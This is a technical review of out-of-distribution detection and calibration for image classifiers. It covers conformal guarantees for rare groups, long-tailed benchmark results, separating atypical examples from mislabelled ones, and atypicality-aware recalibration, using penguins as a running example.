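K, S and Krishnan (2026) use no calibration examples in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. The structure of their generative model lets them calculate exactly the averages and variances that the test needs, and they derive an approximate threshold from these. The test judges whole batches, and its false alarm rate is correct only if the model matches the real population. If the model has the penguins' frequency wrong, a large enough batch of legitimate pictures could fail the test.

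### Guarantees for each group

The obvious remedy is Mondrian calibration, which calibrates each group separately so that penguins are compared only with other penguins. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) compares pooled and separate calibration on data divided into six bins. Legitimate data should have an average p-value of 0.5 in each bin. With pooled calibration, the averages ranged from 0.66 in the lowest bin to 0.33 in the highest, although the overall check looked perfect. Calibrating each bin separately brought every average to 0.5.

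Separate calibration needs enough examples in each group, and rare groups have few. With $n$ calibration penguins, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$. With ten, that is about 0.09, so a detector with $\alpha$ at 5% can never flag an input that it compares with penguins. Flagging any such input requires at least 19 calibration penguins. With fewer, the guarantee holds only because the detector accepts everything classified as a penguin, including toasters.

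A developer might instead set the threshold at the highest score among the available penguins, but this breaks the guarantee. With nine calibration penguins, the next one has a 1 in 10 chance of scoring higher than all of them, so the false alarm rate is 10% instead of 5%. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) found this dilemma in predictions for patients with Alzheimer's disease. Separate calibration fell short of its target for subgroups with few calibration patients, and pooled calibration fell short for subgroups whose prediction errors had a heavier tail than the population's.

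A guarantee is also hard to check for small groups. *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (2026) applied separate calibration to checks on passport-style photographs. For rare problems, such as a face not pointing at the camera, estimates of how well the guarantee held varied widely. Most of the reduction in false positives came from an ordinary statistical model in an earlier step. The conformal step added the guarantee but did not improve accuracy.

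Even a guarantee for each class holds only on average over that class. *Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet* (2026) calibrated separately for each predicted class of astronomical event. At a threshold of 5%, the false alarm rate among legitimate events with high anomaly scores was closer to 25%. Some concentration of false alarms among these events is unavoidable, because a detector flags the inputs with the highest anomaly scores. A guarantee for birds therefore may not hold for penguins unless penguins are calibrated as a separate group.

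Developers also cannot solve the problem by making the groups ever smaller. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) cites a proof that no method can give a useful guarantee for every possible input from a finite sample without assumptions about the distribution. Developers can get guarantees for groups that they define in advance and have enough examples of. A kind of bird that nobody thought to list, or that appears only once in the training data, is covered only by the guarantee that holds on average across all inputs.

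## Benchmark experiments on which legitimate inputs are rejected

Benchmark scores are averages too. The usual FPR95 fixes the overall false alarm rate at 5% but leaves open who bears it. Suppose that a long tail supplies 10% of the inputs and has a false alarm rate of 30%. The overall rate is a weighted average, so the rate $r$ for all other inputs satisfies

$$0.10 \times 30\% + 0.90 \times r = 5\%$$

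and $r$ is only 2.2%. An input from the tail is then nearly 14 times as likely to cause a false alarm as any other input. A detector with a rate of 5% in both groups could have exactly the same FPR95, and the benchmark would rank the two as equals.

### Making classes rare on purpose

In *Partial and Asymmetric Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained detectors on two versions of CIFAR-10. The ordinary version has the same number of pictures in all ten classes, while in the long-tailed version the most common class has 100 times as many as the rarest. Both versions were tested on legitimate pictures balanced across the classes and foreign pictures from six other datasets. Wang and colleagues use the reversed FPR95, which is the share of legitimate pictures flagged when the detector catches 95% of the foreign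 ones, so the false alarm rate is measured rather than fixed at 5%.

Outlier exposure trains a classifier to assign equal probability to every class when given sample outliers. Its false alarm rate rose from 14.59% on the balanced version to 34.80% on the long-tailed one. Five other methods also got worse, by 14 to 30 percentage points.

Imbalance may not explain the whole rise. The usual method for making the long-tailed version keeps every picture of the most common class and deletes some pictures of the others, which leaves about a quarter of the original 50,000. Training on a balanced set of that size would show how much of the rise comes from having less data.

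Wang and colleagues blame the rare classes, and their main evidence is a plot of the classifier's features for 100 test pictures from each class and 100 foreign pictures. After balanced training, the foreign pictures were separate from all ten classes. After long-tailed training, they were still separate from aeroplanes, cars and birds, which were common, but overlapped heavily with horses and ships, which were rare. Wang and colleagues suggest that the classifier sees too few horses to become confident about them, so it gives them low confidence, as it does foreign pictures.

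A plot like this reduces hundreds of features to two dimensions, and it doesn't give a false alarm rate for horses. Udayangani, Dolatabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection*, come closer to such a rate by counting errors by class on a long-tailed version of CIFAR-100. They report that confusions with out-of-distribution data were substantially more common for the rare classes.

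The sample outliers may also have contributed, because they were unlabelled pictures from a huge web collection and some may have shown horses or ships. Under the usual setup, the classifier gets only about 140 labelled pictures of horses, so a modest number of unlabelled ones among the outliers could teach it to be undecided about horses.

This experiment tests the effect of rarity without the effect of unusual appearance. Horses look like typical animals, and they were rare here only because most of their pictures had been deleted. In a collection of bird pictures, penguins are often both rare and unusual in appearance.

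### Pushing rare classes away from outliers

Standard remedies for class imbalance hardly helped. When Wang and colleagues combined outlier exposure with three of them, including one that gives rare classes more weight in training, the false alarm rate stayed between 33.8% and 37.1%.

Their own method adds a contrastive loss, which acts directly on the features. For a training picture $x$ from a rare class, the loss is

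$$L(x) = -\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} \log \frac{e^{z(x)\cdot z(p)/\tau}}{\sum_{a \in A} e^{z(x)\cdot z(a)/\tau}}$$

Here $P$ contains the other pictures of the same class, and $A$ contains all other pictures of rare classes together with the sample outliers. The product $z(x)\cdot z(p)$ measures how similar pictures $x$ and $p$ are after a further transformation of their features. The constant $\tau$ is 0.1.

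Suppose a horse has a similarity of 0.5 to one other horse and 0.5 to one outlier, and that $A$ contains nothing else. The fraction inside the logarithm is then 0.5. If training moves the outlier away until its similarity is 0.2, the fraction rises to 0.95 and the loss falls. The loss leaves out the common classes because they would swamp the rare ones. It also doesn't pull the outliers towards each other, since they may have nothing in common.

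Over six runs, the average false alarm rate fell from 34.65% to 33.36%. Against house numbers it fell from 16.15% to 12.18%, but against CIFAR-100, whose pictures look much more like the legitimate images, it rose slightly from 56.96% to 57.27%.

It is also unclear how much the focus on rare classes mattered. In another comparison, the false alarm rate was 35.21% without the new loss, 33.05% with the loss applied to all ten classes and 32.63% with it applied to the rarer half, so most of the reduction did not depend on singling out rare classes. The AUROC results support that focus better, at 0.895, 0.897 and 0.911 in the same order.

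The method improved labelling much more than detection. On a long-tailed version of ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes, accuracy on the rarer classes rose from 20.9% to 36.3%, partly because of a separate fine-tuning step. The false alarm rate fell only slightly, from 88.2% to 87.5%.

### Later methods for long-tailed data

Feng, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning*, ran the earlier methods again alongside their own. They also set the threshold to catch 95% of the foreign test pictures, so these are false alarm rates:

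| Method | Long-tailed CIFAR-10 | Long-tailed CIFAR-100 | Long-tailed ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 32.8% | 68.5% | 87.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | 33.0% | 67.7% | 86.8% |
| Feng and colleagues | 27.7% | 62.9% | 73.0% |

The small gain Wang and colleagues reported on CIFAR-10 disappeared in this rerun. On ImageNet, even the best of the three methods rejected nearly three quarters of legitimate pictures, which is too many for a working system. An older method, which sorts the sample outliers into several extra classes, reached 74.0% on ImageNet but labelled fewer of the legitimate pictures correctly.

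Feng and colleagues try to correct two errors at once. Detectors mistake rare classes for foreign inputs, and foreign inputs for common classes. The new method varies $\tau$ from class to class and selects its sample outliers more carefully, sorting candidates by whether they resemble common classes, rare classes or neither. Training uses a mixture for the first three quarters and then only candidates that resemble neither.

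On CIFAR-100, the false alarm rate was 65.8% without either refinement. Varying $\tau$ alone lowered it to 64.9%, selecting outliers alone to 63.3%, and doing both to 62.9%. Selection therefore accounted for most of the reduction, which fits the mathematical point that the sample outliers take the place of an assumption about where foreign inputs fall.

Udayangani and colleagues report a far lower figure, 10.60 on long-tailed CIFAR-10. They started from a classifier pre-trained on a large collection of other pictures, then used a graph network to blend each picture's features with those of its nearest neighbours. Neither step alone improved on outlier exposure, which scored 34.65. Pre-training without the graph scored 36.36, and the graph without pre-training scored 39.22. Using both lowered the score to 14.28, and adjusting the network's internal averages to the new data lowered it further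 to 10.60.

The 10.60 is hard to interpret. Udayangani and colleagues define FPR95 in the usual way, as the share of foreign inputs accepted, but their table repeats figures from Wang and colleagues that measure the share of legitimate inputs flagged. Either the definition is wrong or the table compares two different quantities.

The result also did not hold on ImageNet, where the method scored 82.42 and plain nearest-neighbour distance on pre-trained features scored 78.14 (lower is better). The method builds its graph from a collection of test pictures, both legitimate and out-of-distribution, so the score of a penguin picture could depend on the other pictures in the collection.

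Pre-training seems a sensible way to keep detectors from rejecting rare classes. A network pre-trained on thousands of images of animals and vehicles may not reject horses as out-of-distribution, even if the long-tailed set contains few of them. Pre-training helps less with a disease that is rare in every dataset.

### Rare diseases and ordinary moles

In *MARVEL* (July 2026), Anudeep and Sundaresan extended the long-tailed experiment to photographs of retinas, skin lesions and colorectal tissue. The tail is still artificial, and the most common class has 50 times as many training pictures as the rarest.

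Their system trains three classifiers on shared features, with different degrees of protection for rare classes. For a picture of class $y$, each classifier minimises

$$\log\Big(1 + \sum_{c \ne y} e^{\,f_c - f_y + \tau \log(\pi_c/\pi_y)}\Big)$$

where $f_c$ is the logit for class $c$ and $\pi_c$ is that class's share of the training data. Here $\tau$ sets the strength of the protection and is 0, 1 or 2. When the true class is the rarest and its rival is 50 times as common, the extra term is 3.9 at a strength of 1 and 7.8 at a strength of 2. The rare class's logit has to lead by that much more to achieve the same loss. A fourth component learns only to separate legitimate pictures from sample outliers. The final score averages its output with the probability that the three classifiers give to an extra "outlier" class.

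The system had the best average scores in the comparison on all three datasets, but its AUROC depended heavily on the kind of foreign picture:

| Pictures counted as foreign | Retina | Skin | Tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseases or tissues absent from training | 0.599 | 0.540 | 0.692 |
| Known classes with noise, blur or other damage | 0.958 | 0.964 | 0.948 |
| Everyday photographs | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

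An AUROC of 0.540 is barely better than guessing. At the usual threshold, the detector flagged about 5% of the legitimate skin pictures and 5.3% of the pictures from unseen skin classes. The near-perfect scores on everyday photographs are less impressive than they look because the example outliers used in training were also everyday photographs.

Anudeep and Sundaresan's headline result is a 36.90-point drop in average FPR95 on tissue images, but the comparison is with a competing method that did badly on that measure. The drop was 15.56 points compared with the best competing method on FPR95. Neither figure measures whether rare diseases accounted for a disproportionate share of the false alarms.

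In this benchmark, a rare disease counts as legitimate if the classifier was trained on it, whereas Guha Roy and colleagues counted rare skin conditions as outliers.

Foreign classes can be common in real life. The skin classes that Anudeep and Sundaresan held out as foreign include the melanocytic naevus, which is an ordinary mole. Their published list puts melanoma among both the known and the foreign classes, presumably by mistake.

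### Changed appearance and new classes

Anudeep and Sundaresan also count smartphone photographs of skin cancers as foreign, because most of the training pictures came from dermatoscopes, the magnifying instruments that dermatologists use. The detector flagged 97% of the smartphone pictures. That is a success for a clinic that wants only dermatoscope pictures, but a clinic that treats patients remotely might want the classifier to handle smartphone pictures too.

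The full-spectrum test in *OpenOOD v1.5* counts familiar classes with a changed appearance as legitimate, as the remote clinic would. Under that rule, the damaged pictures in the table would be reclassified as legitimate, and so would smartphone pictures of known diseases. The same scores would then mean that the detector rejects most of the pictures it should accept.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024) built the *ImageNet-OOD* dataset to isolate the other kind of shift. It contains classes missing from the standard ImageNet training set, with as little change in appearance as possible. They concluded that detectors respond more to changed appearance than to new classes, and that recent methods are hardly better than softmax confidence at finding new classes. The medical results follow a similar pattern. A detector may therefore be more likely to flag a legitimate picture with odd lighting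 than a picture of an unknown disease.

Li and colleagues used *ImageNet-OOD* to test how much of the problem comes from the features. They trained a simple classifier on the features of both legitimate and out-of-distribution images, which gave it information that no real detector has. Even this classifier could not fully separate the two groups. With the largest network in the study, which had been trained on internet-scale data, the AUROC was still below 0.95.

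Real detectors do worse, partly because their designers don't know which features the detectors should ignore. Keeping only the most useful features for a given foreign dataset raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 0.10 on average. But the features that worked best for *ImageNet-OOD* made detection worse on pictures of textures and of plants and animals. If toasters were the only foreign inputs, a detector could ignore whatever separates penguins from robins and stop flagging penguins. Since designers don't know what will arrive, the detector has to treat any kind of difference as a sign that an input may be foreign.

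Outlier exposure can also make altered images of known classes harder to classify. Li and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 classifier normally and another with outlier exposure, then tested both on such images. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the out-of-distribution datasets but cut accuracy on the altered images by more than 10%. This is plausibly because the classifier learns to make uncertain predictions on a wide range of unfamiliar images, including some it could otherwise have classified correctly.

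Giving the classifier an explicit "foreign" class doesn't remove the difficulty. In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the foreign class. The network correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

### Pictures with several correct labels

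A legitimate picture can also look suspicious because too many labels fit it, as with the comic-book drawing of a hog. Many ImageNet pictures show objects from more than one class, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mouse.

Li and colleagues measured the effect using human annotations of how many labels fit each picture. Pictures with several valid labels had much higher uncertainty than other legitimate pictures, across several networks and scores. The AUROC for separating them from *ImageNet-OOD* pictures was only about 0.6, which means that in roughly four out of ten pairs with one picture from each group, the detector ranked the legitimate picture as more out-of-distribution.

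These pictures need not be rare or atypical. Cluttered desks are common, and a picture of one would still have more than one correct label however many training examples were added. The horses are a different problem, because more pictures of them would probably help.

The same scores also miss out-of-distribution images that the classifier labels confidently. For example, the classifier was as confident about striped textures as about legitimate images, and detection was close to chance. In a smaller test, Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Because training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, its features for the two overlapped almost completely, and Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537.

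Some researchers try to isolate the part of a model's uncertainty that comes from limited training data, for example by measuring how much several separately trained networks disagree. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty shrinks as legitimate data accumulates, even though out-of-distribution inputs can still appear. In their three-class test, detection got worse as the training set grew. Another drawback is that this uncertainty should stay high wherever training examples are few, so a penguin could keep its high score long after the score for robins had fallen.

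### Forgetting atypical pictures

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Unleashing Mask*, tracked a CIFAR-10 classifier as it trained and measured detection with the energy score. Detection was best around the 60th pass through the data, then got worse while the network was learning its most difficult legitimate examples. During this later stage, the classifier kept getting better at labelling new legitimate pictures, but it also became more confident about out-of-distribution ones.

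Zhu and colleagues looked at the training pictures that the classifier still got wrong at the 60th pass but learned later. Many looked unusual for their class, and they attribute the decline to the classifier memorising these pictures. "Atypical" here means "learned late". Nobody rated the pictures for typicality, and some may simply have been mislabelled.

Their remedy makes a finished classifier forget part of what it learned. Switching off some of its connections at random makes it fail on the difficult pictures first, and its average loss in that state, $\hat{\ell}$, becomes a target. Further training then minimises

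$$|\ell - \hat{\ell}\,|$$

where $\ell$ is the current loss on the legitimate training data. (The published formula also adds $\hat{\ell}$ itself, which is constant and has no effect on training.) A finished classifier has a loss near zero, so this training deliberately makes it worse until it reaches the target.

On CIFAR-10, the share of out-of-distribution images accepted when 5% of legitimate images are rejected (FPR95) fell from 42.69% to 33.29%, and classification accuracy fell from 94.0% to 92.8%. Accuracy fell much more on CIFAR-100, from 74.9% to 64.6%, while FPR95 improved by only four points and AUROC did not improve. A second version avoids the loss of accuracy by using the original network for classification and a pruned copy for detection.

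These scores don't show whether forgetting made atypical pictures more likely to be rejected. The threshold flags 5% of legitimate inputs both before and after forgetting, but which inputs it flags may change. Zhu and colleagues made the network less sure of difficult pictures, so similar pictures in the test set could plausibly make up more of that 5%. Measuring the false alarm rate for the forgotten kinds of pictures would show whether they do.

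In this experiment, fitting difficult examples made out-of-distribution inputs harder to detect, which conflicts with Feldman's argument that a classifier should fit examples of kinds it has seen only once. Using separate networks for classification and detection preserves the classifier's accuracy, but the detector can still reject a penguin that the classifier would label correctly.

### Real frequencies

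None of the artificial tails above reproduces how often rare cases occur in practice. In long-tailed CIFAR-10, the five rarest classes supply about 7% of the training images but half of the legitimate test images. If a detector had a false alarm rate of 60% on those five classes and 10% on the other five, the balanced test would give an overall rate of 35%, close to the result for outlier exposure. If the classes appeared as often as in training, the overall rate would be 13.6%. The benchmark figure would then be far higher than the false alarm rate in daily use and far lower than the rate for the rare classes.

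The experiments with artificial tails also define rarity by class. CIFAR-10 has a label for birds but none for penguins, so to measure false alarms on unusual birds, someone would have to label the kinds within each class or have people rate the pictures for typicality, as Rosch and Mervis did.

Rare groups are also small in the test data. The 2026 study includes only 113 retinal pictures of unseen diseases, spread over 24 conditions, or fewer than five per condition on average. Even 30 pictures would be too few for a precise estimate. If a detector flagged 9 of 30 penguins, its true false alarm rate for penguins could plausibly be from about 17% to 48%.

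## Experiments on separating atypical examples from errors

A classifier can give equally uncertain predictions for atypical and mislabelled training images, although the two need different remedies. Several groups have tried to tell them apart, mostly by tracking how a network learns.

### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of evidence, so more data reduces it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, such as inconsistent labels or heavy camera noise, and more data of the same sort does not reduce it.

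A simple invented model shows why a probability cannot reveal which kind is present. It estimates the chance that a picture has the label "bird" from $n$ earlier pictures of the same kind, $b$ of which had that label:

$$\frac{b+1}{n+2}$$

The estimated probability of the label "bird" is 1/2 both for a kind of picture with no earlier examples and for a kind with 1,000 earlier examples, half labelled "bird" and half "fish". After ten more pictures of each kind, the estimate for the new kind rises to 0.92 if all ten are labelled "bird", while the estimate for the other kind stays at 0.50 if its ten split evenly.

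*A Tale Of Two Long Tails* counts mislabelled pictures as cases of aleatoric uncertainty. The term fits rather loosely when a single robin is mislabelled as an owl, because hundreds of correctly labelled robins leave little doubt about what the picture shows. The classifier may assign a high probability to the picture showing a bird, and a low probability only to the label "owl".

### Extra views during training

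D'souza and colleagues built training sets from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 pictures, knowing which were atypical and which were mislabelled. Each set was 20% atypical, 20% mislabelled and 60% typical. They defined "atypical" in two ways.

One definition of atypical examples was based on how often a picture appeared in the dataset. Of the 50,000 pictures, 10,000 chosen at random appeared once and counted as atypical, and another 10,000 had shuffled labels. The remaining 60% counted as typical and consisted of 15,000 pictures that each appeared twice. This is a very mild form of rarity, since a picture of an ordinary robin counts as atypical if it appears once instead of twice.

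The other definition used the consistency score, the measure that Siddiqui and colleagues used to choose their typical and atypical images. Li and colleagues, in their survey of memorisation, write it as

$$C(x_i) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}\left[f_k(x_i) = y_i\right]$$

where $y_i$ is the picture's label and $f_1$ to $f_K$ are separately trained networks. If 90 of 100 networks that trained without a horse picture still call it a horse, its score is 0.9. Training so many networks is expensive. A cheap substitute counts how often a single network gets the picture right in the course of its training, and the survey reports a rank correlation of 0.85 between the two measures.

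The 20% of pictures with the lowest consistency scores counted as atypical. Some of them could have been mislabelled from the start, but on CIFAR-10 there can't be many. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2024) puts the dataset's share of wrong labels below 0.5%, or fewer than 250 of 50,000 pictures. Even if all of these were among the atypical pictures, they would make up less than 2.5% of that group.

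As a network trained, D'souza and colleagues ranked the pictures by the probability it gave to each picture's label. They compared three ways of training:

1. The network saw every picture unchanged.
2. It saw randomly flipped and cropped versions of every picture.
3. It saw altered versions of every picture for the first three passes through the data. From the fourth pass on, it saw altered versions only of the 20% with the lowest probabilities.

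Without extra views, the ranks of the atypical and mislabelled pictures overlapped more and more, until they no longer separated the two groups by the end of training. With extra views of every picture, the atypical ones rose in the ranking while the mislabelled ones stayed at the bottom until late in training, when they began to rise too, probably because the network was memorising their labels. With extra views of only the uncertain pictures, the two groups stayed separate until the end of training.

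Accuracy on new pictures was less consistent:

| Extra views | CIFAR-10, frequency | CIFAR-10, consistency | CIFAR-100, frequency | CIFAR-100, consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 72.1% | 36.7% | 42.7% |
| All pictures | 67.7% | 77.0% | 54.3% | 60.4% |
| Uncertain pictures only | 83.1% | 85.4% | 48.8% | 56.4% |

Targeting the uncertain pictures gave the best accuracy on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 it did worse than altering everything.

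The targeted method may work mainly by slowing the network's learning of the mislabelled pictures. These make up exactly a fifth of the set, so once the atypical pictures have risen out of the lowest fifth, it must consist largely of mislabelled ones. The network then sees a slightly different version of each one on every pass, which makes the wrong label harder to memorise.

The evidence for separation is a set of plots of how ranks were distributed in each group. The plots show a clear difference between groups, but they don't show how often a developer would be wrong when judging a single picture.

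### When a kind appears only once

Flipped and cropped copies of a picture keep its label. If the only penguin in a training set is mislabelled "fish", every copy is also labelled "fish", and the set has no correctly labelled penguin. The network might learn the wrong label as readily as it would have learned "bird". The pictures in these experiments were rarely so isolated, since CIFAR-10 has thousands of pictures per class.

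This is the difficulty with once-seen examples that Feldman analysed. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in *SoK*, a review of research on memorisation, explain that mislabelled examples and useful rare ones can still differ later, in their effect on other pictures. The influence of training picture $i$ on test picture $j$ is

$$P(\text{right on } j \mid i \text{ in the training set}) - P(\text{right on } j \mid i \text{ left out})$$

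A correctly labelled picture of a penguin may help the classifier recognize another penguin, in which case it has a high influence on that test picture. A useless or mislabelled example does not help with any test picture. Estimating these influences takes hundreds or thousands of training runs, and the test set must include a second penguin with a reliable label.

### What a label adds

Many methods for finding wrong labels compare the classifier's output with the label in the dataset. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, got their most consistent results with the logit margin. For logits $f_k$ and a given label $y$, it is

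$$\max_{k \ne y} f_k - f_y$$

A positive margin means that some other class has a higher logit than the given one. The invented classifier of birds, fish and dogs gives these values:

| Picture and given label | Logits for bird, fish, dog | Highest probability | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin, "bird" | 8, 1, 0 | 0.999 | −7 |
| Penguin, "bird" | 2, 1, −1 | 0.71 | −1 |
| Robin, "fish" | 8, 1, 0 | 0.999 | 7 |
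| Odd penguin, "bird" | 1, 2, −1 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Penguin, "fish" | 2, 1, −1 | 0.71 | 1 |

The margin makes the mislabelled robin easy to identify, even though its highest probability is as high as any other robin's. But a correctly labelled penguin that the classifier gets wrong has the same margin as a mislabelled penguin that the classifier gets right, so wrong labels are harder to find on atypical pictures than on typical ones.

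Pickler and colleagues averaged each picture's probabilities over all passes through the data before computing the margin. They then flagged as many pictures as had wrong labels. Each wrong label a method misses therefore means that one correctly labelled picture is flagged instead, so the share of wrong labels missed equals the share of flagged pictures that are correctly labelled.

On the four datasets with real labelling errors, the best method for each had an error share between 13% and 33%. One of these datasets, a version of CIFAR-10 that people had relabelled, had wrong labels on 9% of its 50,000 pictures. The best method flagged about 4,500 pictures. About 1,050 of these had correct labels, but nobody checked how many of the 1,050 were atypical.

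Random errors were easier to find than human ones. When the researchers gave random wrong labels to 20% of CIFAR-10, the best error share was 7%. People tend to confuse similar classes, so their mistakes look more like the classifier's own. This limits how far the result from D'souza and colleagues applies, because they shuffled labels at random.

### Tests on several kinds of difficulty

Seedat and colleagues compared 13 scores for finding difficult training examples in more than 14,000 experimental set-ups. They made images atypical by shifting them so that part of the object was cut off, or by magnifying them to twice their size.

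Random wrong labels and unrelated pictures were much easier to find than atypical pictures or wrong labels between similar classes. Scores that tracked the classifier's confidence during training did best overall. Most experiments included one kind of difficulty at a time, so they tested whether a score could find atypical pictures among typical ones, not whether it could tell atypical pictures from mislabelled ones. Seedat and colleagues acknowledge that these scores cannot identify which kind of difficulty a dataset contains.

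Other work finds the same overlap. *Laplace Sample Information* (2025) measures how much information each training example contributes to a model. Mislabelled pictures, out-of-place pictures and pictures taken from unusual angles all scored high. One high-scoring picture showed a car but was grouped with the radios. *An Adaptive Data cleaning Framework for Noisy Label Detection* (2026) warns that a cutoff on EL2N, a measure of prediction error during training, may discard informative hard examples along with corrupted ones.

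Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, tried to separate the two by adding up a signed score over the whole of training. The score starts from entropy, which is high when a classifier spreads its probability over several classes. They give it a plus sign when the classifier's top choice matches the label and a minus sign when it does not:

$$\text{SEI}(x,y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \pm H\left(p^{(t)}(x)\right)$$

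Here $p^{(t)}(x)$ is the classifier's output on pass $t$ and $H$ is its entropy. Suppose the classifier gets a hard but correctly labelled picture wrong for 40 passes, with an entropy of 1.0, then right for 110 passes, with an entropy of 0.6. The picture's total is −40 + 66 = 26. A mislabelled picture with an entropy of 0.8 and a prediction that never matches its label has a total of −120 over the same 150 passes. Without the signs, the totals would be 106 and 120.

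Using these signs raised the F1 score from 35% to 48% on skin images with 10% wrong labels, which were made to resemble a classifier's typical confusions. F1 combines the share of wrong labels found with the share of flags that are right. If a method flags as many pictures as have wrong labels, an F1 of 48% means that just over half of the flagged pictures have correct labels. F1 reached 80% with 50% wrong labels, but few developers would knowingly train on such a dataset. On chest X-rays with real labelling errors, it was 84%. The method assumes that each picture has one correct label, so it does not cover cases where experts disagree. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) also uses changes during training to look for correctly labelled pictures that are hard to learn.

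### Pictures that every classifier gets wrong

A picture that one classifier gets wrong might be hard only for that classifier, so Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, looked at pictures that many classifiers get wrong. People have relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures twice, which let Guo check the original labels and find that about 11% were wrong.

All 66 classifiers in the main group disagreed with the label on 1,892 pictures. Of the 1,833 that the relabelling could settle, 61% had a wrong label, and another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. Only 204 pictures (11%) were the kind that someone looking for hard examples would want, showing a single, correctly labelled object that none of the classifiers named.

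The share of misclassified pictures with wrong labels depends on how strict the test is. Among pictures that one particular classifier got wrong, the share was 28%. It rose by a factor of about 1.4 each time a stricter test halved the number of remaining pictures. A researcher who treated the most consistently misclassified ImageNet pictures as "atypical" would therefore collect mostly labelling errors. The risk is smaller on CIFAR-10 because it has so few wrong labels.

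Failure with every classifier also does not reliably indicate a wrong label, since 39% of the pictures that failed this way were labelled correctly. By Guo's figures, about a fifth of all wrongly labelled pictures failed with every classifier, compared with under 2% of correctly labelled ones, but the correctly labelled group was much larger.

Human checks can help greatly in separating atypical examples from errors. People selected clear pictures of single objects for ImageNet-A, a test set of pictures that classifiers get wrong. In Guo's audit, one annotator found wrong labels on 10% of the ImageNet-A pictures, a rate no higher than in ordinary ImageNet.

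### Confidence and atypicality together

The methods above try to sort training data, whereas Yuksekgonul and colleagues ask how far to trust a prediction about an unusual input. Their atypicality score for an input is high if the input is improbable even under the class that fits it best. They also define the atypicality of a class $c$ as $-\log P(c)$, where $P(c)$ is the class's share of the data, so a class that makes up 1% scores 4.6 and one that makes up half scores 0.7. A penguin is an atypical input within the class of birds, while a rare disease can be an atypical class even if every case matches the textbook description.

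They combine input atypicality with confidence to describe four kinds of prediction:

| | Typical input | Atypical input |
|---|---|---|
| **High confidence** | Reliable, such as a golden retriever that resembles many training pictures | Extrapolation, such as a toy hog unlike anything in training |
| **Low confidence** | Ambiguous, such as a comic-book hog that fits two labels | Untrustworthy, such as an origami hog |

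The two low-confidence cases need different fixes. Adding more origami hogs to the training data would probably help with the origami hog, but the comic-book hog needs a second label or a clearer question. The four groups do not correspond exactly to epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, since an untrustworthy prediction can involve both.

A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of its predictions with 80% confidence are right. The main finding was that, among predictions with similar confidence, those for atypical inputs were right less often. This held for image classifiers trained on balanced classes, for those trained on unbalanced classes (using class atypicality), and for a language model sorting text into categories. A prediction with a confidence of 0.71 may therefore deserve less trust if it concerns an atypical bird than if it concerns a typical one.

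Yuksekgonul and colleagues also prove a version of this for logistic regression, a simple classifier, when the inputs follow a bell curve and have only a weak effect on the label. Under those conditions the classifier is overconfident on average, and more so for inputs farther from the centre. Estimation error could cause this. In an invented example where the true coefficient is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.6, the classifier is 65% confident for an input of 1, when its prediction has a 62% chance of being correct. For an input of 2, it is 77% confident when the chance is 73%. The proof covers a much simpler setting than a deep network, so the experiments are stronger evidence for image classifiers.

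### Recalibration and the skin-lesion study

Temperature scaling, a common way to correct overconfidence, divides all the log-probabilities by one number, the temperature, and then rescales the resulting probabilities to add up to 1. A higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly over the classes. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues fitted a separate temperature to each level of atypicality, the more atypical groups needed higher temperatures.

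Their own method therefore lets the adjustment vary with the input:

$$\log P_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \phi(a)\,\log P(y \mid x) + S_y + \text{constant}$$

$$\phi(a) = c_2 a^2 + c_1 a + c_0$$

A smaller $\phi$ acts like a higher temperature. Each class has its own correction $S_y$, a single number that tends to be larger for rare classes. For a classifier with nine classes, the method learns only twelve numbers in total, using labelled pictures held back for calibration.

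The classifier gives the penguin probabilities of 0.71 for bird, 0.26 for fish and 0.04 for dog. If the penguin's atypicality gives a $\phi$ of 0.5 and the class corrections are zero, these become 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12. The classifier still labels it a bird, but with less confidence.

The researchers tested the method on photographs of skin conditions in nine classes, comparing it with ordinary temperature scaling and with temperature scaling fitted separately to each group of skin tones. The new method's accuracy was 0.69 in its worst group, while the other two methods reached only 0.63 in their best. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.072 in the new method's worst group, close to the others' 0.062 in their best. The new method used no information about anyone's skin tone. The researchers suggest that some groups had too few calibration pictures for a separate fit, since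 one had 131 and another 1,950.

The class corrections alone might explain the higher accuracy, so it is not clear evidence that measuring atypicality helped. Temperature scaling cannot change accuracy, because dividing every log-probability by the same number leaves the top label in place. The new method can change accuracy only through its class corrections, which don't depend on how unusual a picture is. Atypicality may still have contributed, since the class corrections count for more when $\phi$ is small. Running the method with the class corrections and a constant $\phi$ would show how much of the gain came from atypicality.

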